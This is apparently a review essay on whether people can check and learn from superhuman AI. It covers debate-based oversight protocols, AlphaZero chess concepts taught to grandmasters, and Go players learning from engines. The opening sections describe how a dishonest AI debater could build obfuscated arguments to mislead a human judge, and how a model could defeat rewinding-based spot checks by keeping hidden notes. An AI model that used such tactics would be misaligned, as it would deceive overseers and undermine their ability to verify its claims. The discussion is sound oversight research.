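Bob's strategy requires him to know the correct result at every midpoint. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people and found that a dishonest debater could often keep an equally able opponent from knowing this. The dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know it contains a flaw, but neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

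They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the possible divisors into two equal ranges and says that neither contains a real one. Bob knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, here about 2^1024, so if each choice halves the range, roughly a thousand correct choices in a row would lead him to a factor. Nobody knows a practical way to make those choices, and Bob has almost no chance of guessing them all.

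An honest Bob can therefore only protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge has little evidence to tell the two cases apart. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who inspects 100 of them at random will miss the flaw 90% of the time. When that happens, every step the judge has inspected will be correct, as it would be in a sound argument.

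Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool anyone, because Bob could explain that failing to find a factor of such a number means very little. They were more worried by their debates about physics because, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the overall answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, several of the subclaims will probably be false, and together they can support almost anything.

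Honest experts face a related difficulty. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. An expert's reasoning is short because it relies on concepts that the expert may trust from long experience. Without those concepts the argument is much longer, and the expert may no longer be able to find its errors. This suggests that tacit knowledge, which is hard to teach, is also hard to put in a form that someone else can check.

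### Two replies and what they assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol that prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out all her reasoning, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that one. To defend her claim about RSA-2048, Alice would have to record a failed division for every possible divisor, which is physically impossible. Bob can check any record short enough for Alice to write. An honest debater can therefore win with a moderate amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the record is, if small changes in human opinion don't change the result of the calculation.

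The protocol allows for disagreement among people. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She must estimate what share of people would agree that the study has this flaw, such as three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

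All this assumes that there is a complete argument that people could check given enough time, that the model can write it down, and that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately. The model may be unable to write such an argument in the cases where an overseer would most want help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable system might reach an answer quickly even though any version people could check would be far too long to write.

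*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate that does not require the full record. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach something a person can judge. Bob only has to give estimates that Alice cannot show to be wrong, and no longer has to find the flaw.

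Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she again hides a flaw among ten parts of that subclaim, his next estimate will be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so obfuscation earns her very little.

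But Bob can also attack a sound argument by giving many of its parts slightly low probabilities. An honest Alice is sure of a good result only if she knows the answer to every part and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of the argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

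probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of them have since corrected it. If Alice can't find a stable argument, she tends to lose even when she is right. This protects the judge from false claims, but it also means the judge rejects some true ones.

The 1,024-step calculation is a bad case for this protocol. Each halving produces two parts that must both be correct, so ρ is 2, and over ten halvings the doubt can grow by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The guarantee is then no better than checking every step. The protocol works much better for arguments that weigh many separate pieces of evidence. In an example adapted from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject, 66 of them, support a certain assumption. If there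 is no majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of exposing an error. Ten picks would expose one about 95% of the time.

If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, one error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues propose a protocol in which he can win at once by showing that her claim is this delicate. Honesty is then the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whereas the 2025 guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assumptions about how people judge.

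### What a verdict costs

The judge's own part can be very cheap. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many binary digits the judge has to read. In a calculation made up of 1,024 simple logical operations, Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that he disputes. The judge reads ten digits to find out which one he means, then one digit for each of its two inputs and one for its output:

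log₂ 1,024 + 3 = 13

For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of digits of the debate that the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But a human judgment may take much longer than reading a digit. The debaters in this model are also all-powerful, so an honest Bob always knows where the flaw is. Obfuscated arguments make the flaw hard to find, and the count of 13 digits does not include the work of finding it.

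Debate also needs a Bob who reliably opposes lies. Chen and colleagues object that it assumes two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They return to a single prover and require the calculation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgments in it are wrong. A false result then needs many false judgments, so random checks will probably find one. If more than 10% of the judgments would have to be false, 44 random checks would miss them all less than 1% of the time, however many judgments the calculation contains.

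Spot checks work only if the model commits to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does this by saving the model's state, asking a question, restoring the saved state and asking another. The model cannot fit its later answers to the earlier questions because it has no memory of them. In a test with an image classifier in place of human judgment, the verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, even though the largest calculation used the classifier 67 million times. The method fails if the model can keep notes where the reset does not erase them.

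Robustness, like stability, rules out chains of reasoning in which a single mistake would ruin the result. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of such a chain if someone writes it as a formal proof, but most plans and policies have no formal version.

### Where the three views part

McGinn thinks some concepts are permanently out of human reach, and Deutsch thinks none are. Relying on checking does not entirely avoid this question of whether a learner can hold the knowledge at all. Irving and colleagues concede that sophisticated arguments will use concepts the judge does not understand. The judge can still check that the debaters followed a concept's rules if those rules are exact, but otherwise needs some grasp of the concept to say whether a step is right.

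Another question is why a lesson or a debate fails. The gap in ability may be too large, or the explanation may just be poor. Obfuscated arguments suggest a third possibility, that an honest and articulate Bob can fail to convince the judge because he has no short argument.

The third disagreement is about whether checking can replace understanding. A check covers only the claim being checked. The colour-blind man has established that the balls differ, but his friend could still lie to him about which one is red. Still, a pupil who can check a teacher's claims has some protection against false lessons, so checking could make it safer to learn from a machine that nobody fully trusts.

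## AlphaZero's chess concepts and four grandmasters

Checking a machine's lessons is useful only if people can learn from the machine. In the most direct test of whether they can, Schut and colleagues tried to teach four grandmasters ideas taken from Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. All four solved more puzzles afterwards, but the study was very small, and the players could have improved for reasons other than learning new concepts.

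### Human ideas inside the machine

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the network repeatedly to explore continuations before the program moves. Inside the network, the position passes through about twenty layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers.

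In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess ideas in those numbers. They used linear probes, which multiply each number in a layer by a weight and add up the results. They adjusted the weights until the total predicted some feature of the position, such as whether the side to move still has both bishops, then tested the probe on new positions. They built probes for parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish, a leading engine, and for 116 other concepts, using positions from 100,000 human games.

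Many of the probes worked well, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many concepts were barely detectable for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps, then appeared quickly. After 128,000 steps, the network's piece values were close to the ones human beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, compared games between successive versions and noticed a similar order of development, with the program learning what the pieces are worth before it learned to judge whether an attack on the king would succeed.

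A successful probe shows the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, the probes found a Stockfish measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces in the early layers, yet this measure contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Probe accuracy also tended to stop rising about halfway through the network, and sometimes fell, much as Lomasov and colleagues later found in a different chess network. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. More probes of the same kind would not have helped, because a probe can only find a concept someone has already defined.

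### Finding ideas without names

Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices instead. When AlphaZero searches a position, it settles on one line of play and leaves others that it evaluates as worse. If it chose the better line because of some idea, that idea should show up in the network's activity more strongly along the better line than along the worse one. The researchers therefore looked for a concept vector, a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for one idea, by solving this problem:

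minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t up to T

Here v is the concept vector, a list of *d* weights. z⁺_t lists the activity of one layer after *t* moves of the chosen line, and z⁻_t does the same for the worse line. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Keeping the sum of the weights small pushes most of them to zero, so the vector contains as little as possible beyond what separates the two lines.

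Suppose a layer had only three numbers. Along the chosen line they are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), and along the worse line they are (2, 1, 1) and then (4, 2, 1). Only the second number is higher along the chosen line both times. A vector of zeros satisfies the condition as printed, so a working version needs a minimum difference. If the minimum is 1, the solution is (0, 0.25, 0), which gives the first and third numbers no weight.

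The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers each. A line of 20 moves supplies only 20 conditions, which many vectors will meet by chance. The researchers added conditions by comparing the chosen line with worse lines that branch off from it at later moves. They also reversed the inequality to look for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

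A vector that separates two lines in one position may not represent an idea that is useful in others. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which should help whoever acquires it, so they tested each candidate by trying to teach it to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than one in five of the positions. It learned from prototypes, which are positions where the concept vector favours the chosen line at every step. The student trained to match the teacher's move probabilities on some prototypes, a form of distillation, and was then tested on others it had not seen.

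Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on new prototypes than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, the prototype-trained students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. They also improved more on random test positions, so the prototypes evidently taught some general chess as well as the concept. Schut and colleagues dropped 97.6% of the candidate vectors at this stage.

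They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts for not being novel. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. To test novelty, the researchers compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. "Novel" here means that the concept does not appear in human games, at least as AlphaZero's network represents those games. A concept could therefore count as novel even if grandmasters know it but rarely play it.

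### Four pupils

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first described the human test in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which gives the scores as percentages. The 2025 version adds the counts. The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. All four have held world titles. The published results do not show which scores belong to which player.

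Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first spent two hours choosing moves in four puzzles per concept and writing down their reasoning. They then spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its main continuations. Finally, they spent two hours solving new puzzles for the same concepts. The players were never told which concept a puzzle belonged to, and nobody explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct only if both the move and the reasoning were right.

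| Player | Before | After | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) or 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) or 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The two figures for the fourth player are slightly inconsistent. The preprint's 44% matches 7 out of 16. The 2025 version prints 7 out of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points is only possible with 16 puzzles. Either way, this player solved one more puzzle than before. Almost half of the total gain came from the player who had started at zero.

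### One idea learned, one not

The concept that Schut and colleagues describe most fully involves small moves that create a weakness to exploit much later. In one puzzle, White has to choose a square for a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which invites Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as if the bishop had gone there at once, except that Black's pawn stands on h6.

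That pawn helps to shelter Black's king, so moving it makes the king easier to attack. A few moves later White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the scale that beginners learn, for a knight and a bishop worth three each. This sacrifice gives White the better game if the pawn is on h6, but loses if it is still on h7. According to the Lichess post, the pawn's advance also weakens Black's plan to push a different pawn towards White's king.

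A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move that keeps a Black knight off a strong square and guards a pawn. The move also prepares a push of the pawn in front of White's king, which players normally avoid because it exposes the king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but said the pawn push was "not natural".

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues say it is not clear exactly what the positions have in common. They compared the vector with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't define the concept. If the grandmaster did learn it, it may have passed from machine to person as tacit knowledge, without anyone putting it into words.

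The preprint also discusses a concept that the grandmasters did not learn, in which AlphaZero prioritizes space over material. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, which anybody can count. Space is the territory in which a side's pieces can move freely, usually behind its own advanced pawns. A cramped opponent may be unable to bring pieces across the board in time to defend, but that could take twenty moves to matter, while a pawn sacrificed for space is lost at once. Grandmasters know about such sacrifices and sometimes make them. They would have to learn from AlphaZero how much material a given amount of space is worth in a particular position, and four worked examples may be too few for that.

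Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but gave the idea too little weight and rejected it. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players have firm expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero formed its own. If so, part of what players could learn from AlphaZero is to weigh familiar concepts differently. This would be less alien than the phrase "superhuman knowledge" suggests, but not necessarily easier to teach, because people usually learn how much each concept matters through long experience.

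### How strong the evidence is

Eleven extra puzzles is a small gain. If the lesson had done nothing and both sets of puzzles were equally hard, each player would have been as likely to get worse as to improve, and the chance of all four improving would have been at most 1 in 16.

Schut and colleagues also analyse the 13 concepts separately. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. They report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average about seven standard errors above zero and all but rule out luck. That standard error looks too small. Even if the changes in score varied as little as these counts allow, it would be about 0.32, and the average would be fewer than three standard errors above zero. Luck would still be an unlikely explanation, but the result is much less secure than the published figure implies.

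As a control, some student networks trained on random positions, which showed how much any practice with a strong teacher would help. The grandmaster study had no similar control, such as a group that spent the hour on AlphaZero's moves in random positions or simply on more puzzles. Ordinary study of engine games would have been an especially useful comparison, because top players already learn that way. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the AlphaGo researcher David Silver describes Go professionals adopting AlphaGo Zero's opening patterns.

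Without such a comparison, the players may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think top players are less prone to it because they look for unobvious moves anyway. Since each player studied different concepts, they could have tested this with little extra work by giving every player some puzzles from another player's concepts in the last phase. If the players had only learned to look for strange moves, their scores on those puzzles would have risen too.

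The concept applied in every test puzzle, so a grandmaster who had learned to provoke pawn moves at every opportunity could have scored well here and lost games elsewhere. The test should have included some positions that resemble the prototypes but in which the natural move is best.

Randomly assigning puzzles to the two phases protects against a deliberate or systematic difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one phase could still easily be harder by chance.

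The grandmasters were scored on their agreement with AlphaZero, whose choices are sometimes arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times from different random starting points and looked at a famous opening in which Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Before any search, two of the networks gave about 90% of their probability to a knight move, and the other two gave more than 85% to a pawn move. A pupil who matched one network's first choice could therefore have been marked wrong against another's. Schut and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. Scoring each answer by how much it worsened the player's winning chances, ideally according to a different engine, would have been safer.

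The Lichess post raises another doubt. Its writer thinks that strong players often know a concept and notice it in the position, but overlook a critical move somewhere in the variations. The bishop puzzle is a fair example, since the point of provoking the pawn depends on a queen sacrifice several moves later. On this view, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well, and there was no missing concept to teach. This could explain their low scores at the start, but it explains their improvement less well, because an hour of study would hardly have made a world champion better at calculating. The study might have shown them which moves were worth calculating, which is at least part of what a good chess concept does.

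The study could not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn, even if all 13 concepts had transferred perfectly. The researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidate concepts, keeping those that another network could learn from examples. They also looked only for concepts that take the form of a single direction in one layer. They chose players from the top 0.004% of those with an international ranking, because they expected that only experts at the frontier could learn the concepts from examples alone. Kramnik had also analysed AlphaZero's play before the study. It is unknown what a club player would learn from the same hour.

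Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human test. AlphaZero's code and the players' individual answers are private, but the puzzles are public, so other researchers could give them to more strong players and include a proper comparison group. The search for concepts inside the engine is easier to repeat. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and the paper's code is public.

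### Putting engine moves into words

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because a written description might have distorted the concepts. Most chess players would need more help than examples alone. Even the best players find it hard to say why they disagree with an engine. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why".

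Cui and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, a language model, to turn Stockfish's plan for a puzzle into a short description. Thirty university students, most of them amateurs with online ratings below 2,000, then played out puzzles with no help, with the model's description or with the solution from a chess book. The score was the student's estimated chance of winning at the end, against an opponent who tried several replies at each turn and followed the one the student handled worst. Perfect play would have scored 0.722. Students averaged 0.437 with no help, 0.513 with the model's description and 0.531 with the book's solution.

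The model's description did better than the book's, at 0.604 against 0.573, when the opponent always played the engine's first choice. It seems to have conveyed the main line well but prepared students less well for other replies, much as a list of instructions would. The students were playing the same puzzle they had just read about, so the experiment measured how well they could follow advice. There was no later test on new puzzles to show whether they had learned anything.

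Names of concepts were much less useful than descriptions of moves. When o3 itself had to solve puzzles, it scored 0.622 with no help and 0.611 with a list of the relevant themes, such as "fork" (one piece attacking two others). With a description based on Stockfish's plan, it scored 0.813. o3 had already learned the vocabulary, but a theme doesn't specify which piece to move. This is another reason to doubt that coining words for AlphaZero's concepts would be enough to teach them.

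In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test whether an explanation that helps with one position also helps with others. They ask a language model why an engine prefers one move to another, and require the answer as a motif, a small program that returns yes or no for any position. The motif should be true of positions that arise from good play after the better move, and false of positions after the weaker one. It should also be false of "nearby negatives", in which the player starts with the better move but later throws the advantage away. These often look much like the good positions, so they reveal when a motif relies on an irrelevant detail. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

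Language models did very badly when Press and Golubev simply asked them for motifs. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. One of its motifs was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. That was true of the examples it had seen, but also of every nearby negative, so it didn't explain which side was better.

Press and Golubev then had the models start by building a stock of motifs. The procedure keeps a model's proposed motif if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and does not largely duplicate an existing motif. Being ahead in material, for instance, is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. With motifs from this stock, Fable 5's average rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models tested.

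That is a large improvement, but the scale is odd. A motif assigned to each position by coin toss would average about 35%, because it would rarely be wrong about a whole group. The scores therefore show that the models now choose irrelevant details less often, not that their explanations are right 30% of the time. Press and Golubev also found that higher-scoring sets of motifs agreed more often with Stockfish about which line was better, so the measure is still informative.

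Human experts were less decisive. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the one from the new method in about 60% of 232 responses, with a margin of error that includes 50%. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. With this much disagreement, their approval is a poor substitute for testing what a reader can do after reading an explanation. The method can put into words why a move is good, but so far its explanations contain little that human players didn't already know. Most of the common motifs, such as extra material or a pair of bishops, are familiar to every serious player.

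In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) present QUEEN, which feeds the internal activity of a network from the chess engine Leela into a small language model. They first trained the connection between the two with questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a given square. In each later round, QUEEN explained the positions that would follow its best candidate moves, combined those explanations into an explanation of the current position, and learned to produce the result directly. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's rating for fast games on Lichess. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model, reached 2,071.

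QUEEN comes close to the talking AlphaZero that Kim and colleagues imagined, but it may not explain what makes the engine strong. Its first example explanations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which learned to talk about chess from human writing, so QUEEN probably describes the network's choices in ordinary human terms. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the quality of the explanations by how well QUEEN plays and solves puzzles, and by how coherent other language models rate its prose. A program could do well on all of these measures and still give a reason for a move that had little to do with why the network chose it.

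*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) also pairs a language model with a chess engine and finds a more modest benefit. GPT-5 wrote two or three sentences about every move of a game, routine or decisive. The paired system wrote a clause about a routine move and a paragraph when the engine's internal representation of the position changed sharply. A player reading the paired system's commentary would at least know which moments to study, though the words would still come from the language model.

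## What players have learned from engines by study and imitation

Most players who learn from engines get no commentary. They see the engine's top move and the expected continuation, and must work out the reasons themselves. Professional Go offers the best evidence of how much people gain this way, because engines overtook professionals suddenly and archives hold the moves of almost every important game. Chess endgames offer an older and purer case, in which programs have played perfectly since the 1970s with no reasoning behind their moves that could be explained.

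### Perfect play without principles

An endgame tablebase lists the best possible result for every arrangement of a few pieces. To build one for a queen against a rook, a program first marks every position in which the side with the queen has given mate or safely captured the rook. It then marks each position from which that side can reach a marked one, and each position in which every move by the other side leads to a marked one, and repeats this until it can mark no more. Two kings, a queen and a rook can stand on the board in at most 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 ways, or about 15 million, so a computer of the 1970s could complete the table. The number of repetitions needed to mark a position gives its distance from the win, but no step in the procedure resembles a plan.

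Textbooks treated queen against rook as a routine win for the queen. In 1978 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had his database defend the rook's side against Walter Browne, a grandmaster who won the US championship six times. The rules gave Browne 50 moves to capture the rook or give mate, and he failed, although perfect play never needs more than 31. The database often moved the rook far from its king, which human defenders avoided because it looked suicidal. Browne studied the ending, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. He had evidently learned something, but two games are too few to tell whether he had found a general method or had just got used to strange defences.

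In the 1980s John Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, attempted the harder task of mastering two bishops against a knight. Experts had thought the side with the knight could often draw this ending, until another of Thompson's databases showed that the bishops nearly always win, in up to 66 moves. Roycroft improved with long study but never mastered the ending.

A tablebase can grade every move a pupil makes, without error, by showing whether the win has come closer, so lack of feedback was not the obstacle. But it gives no rule that groups positions together, as the rule of the three squares does for a king and pawn. Perhaps no short rules exist for the two bishops, or nobody has found them yet.

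### Rules that helped and rules that harmed

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence who took an interest in Roycroft's attempt, wanted machines to supply such rules. In 1988 he proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner only has to make better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner must also state what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner must teach people well enough that they perform better than they would by studying the same data alone. This last standard requires the comparison group that the experiment with the four grandmasters lacked.

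In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested whether a program that learns logical rules from examples could teach people what it had learned. They chose a relational concept, one that depends on how several things are connected, as "great-grandparent" does. Participants who saw only the examples could not work out the concept, but those who received the program's rule could apply it correctly. Some ideas are therefore hard for people to discover but easy to use once someone states them.

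A correct rule can also harm learners. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a simple two-player game with machine-made rules. Some rules helped, but others left learners worse off than people who had worked alone. To explain the difference, they argue that a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than working out the answer without it.

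Noughts and crosses shows how the second limit can fail. A player can quickly apply the rule "Make a move that threatens two lines at once" because the lines are visible. The rule "Make a move after which, whatever the opponent replies, you can threaten two lines at once" is equally correct and still short, but the player has to imagine every reply and search for a double threat after each. A learner may do better to ignore this second rule and look at the board.

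### Go professionals after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has reached an Elo rating of 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With a gap of 1,285 points, even a human rated 3,900 would win only about one game in 1,600, so the program's rating comes from games against other programs.

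One move by its predecessor, AlphaGo, shows what players can learn from an example without an explanation. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn as children to make this move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver says in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that people now consider the fifth-line version reasonable. One game was enough to show players that the old rule had exceptions, but they still had to work out when those exceptions applied.

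They could study such questions at home from February 2017, when the free program Leela adopted AlphaGo's methods. For any position, programs like it show several candidate moves, the probability of winning after each, and the likely next five to ten moves. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) quotes Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, who uses the probabilities to find mistakes. Professionals used to look for mistakes by replaying their games together and arguing about them.

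Their play improved soon afterwards. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. They scored each move by comparing it with the choice of KataGo, a superhuman engine:

quality = 100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the player's move)

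A player's move scores 97 if it gives a 49% chance of winning and KataGo's move gives 52%. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Choi and colleagues looked more closely at 2015 to 2019, using the first 30 moves of 24,973 games. Before Leela's update, professionals' moves in this phase lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win probability compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points (30.5%) smaller. The strongest tenth of players eventually reduced their loss by up to 44.8%, and the weakest fifth by up to 49.3%. The skill gap between player and engine therefore made little difference to how much players improved, at least within the range of professional ability.

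Three comparisons suggest that the engines caused professionals to improve around 2017, though there might have been other reasons. Players under 27, who probably used the engines more, improved more than older players. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted much less interest. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Military service may also have left them less time to practise, so this last comparison is not decisive.

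Weaker machines can help too, but apparently by giving players practice. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied chess computers between 1970 and 2000, when most were much weaker than the best humans. Western Europeans could buy them from 1977, but Soviet players could not until about 1989. Choi and colleagues report that the benefits went to players weaker than the computers, who gained a practice partner when human ones were scarce. They found no improvement among professional Go players, who had plenty of strong opponents, after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program rated almost 2,000 points below the best humans. Practice alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gains of 2017.

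### Memory or judgement

Professionals can prepare openings at home with an engine and play them from memory, so they may score well without understanding anything new. If memorization accounts for most of the improvement, the improvement should appear early in the game and disappear once the position is unfamiliar.

Much of it does appear early. Choi and colleagues report how much more the younger players improved than the older ones, in percentage points per move. The difference is 0.203 over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. Multiplying each figure by its number of moves gives a rough estimate of how much of the extra improvement came in the first 30:

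(0.203 × 30) / (0.050 × 180) = 6.09 / 9.00 ≈ 68%

The remaining 2.91 points are spread over 150 moves, about 0.02 points each, a tenth of the rate in the opening. Choi and colleagues suggest that players had the most to learn where there were the most possibilities and they had relied on convention. The measure may exaggerate the contrast. When one side is already winning easily, a poor move barely changes the win probability, so the measure would barely reflect what players learned about the later stages.

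Shin and colleagues tried several ways to rule out memorisation. In one, they removed the professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. Copying KataGo's first choices therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement. But the remaining 60% could still include memorised moves, such as a different engine's first choice or KataGo's second.

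Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the database. No one could have memorised the whole sequence. However, Go openings usually develop in the four corners, and a player may know the pattern in each corner by heart even if nobody has seen that combination before. With only five favourite patterns per corner, there are 5^4, or 625, combinations, and many more orders in which to play them.

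In another test, Shin and colleagues looked only at players' replies immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations. These replies also improved, which counts against the idea that players had merely learned the engine's main lines. But the departure can come very early. In their example, it is the third move of the game, and a professional could easily have prepared for it.

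Together, the tests make it likely that players learned more than fixed sequences. They may have learned which corner patterns are good and how the rest of the board affects the choice between them. This transfer would be limited, because a professional game lasts about 220 moves and Shin and colleagues can show gains only up to move 50. A more direct test would have professionals play from positions with about ten randomly placed stones, before and after studying with an engine, and compare them with a group that studied without one.

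Since an engine did the scoring, players could also have raised their scores by copying its style without playing better. Wins are a better measure, but nobody wins more often if everyone improves equally, so Choi and colleagues compared age groups. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Some of that increase came from age, as teenagers matured and veterans declined. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated the gain at 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of it.

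### New moves and fewer styles

Shin and colleagues argue that engines helped by encouraging players to try new moves. For each game, they identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. This move tended to come earlier after 2016. Before then, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves at the same stage, but afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points.

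This is weak evidence that novelty caused the improvement. Each game has only one novel move by this definition, or about one in 60 of the moves examined. Novel moves improved by 0.52 points more than other moves, which improved by 0.60, but that difference adds less than 0.01 points to the average improvement. Novelty may have helped indirectly by leading to better positions later, but the calculation does not measure that.

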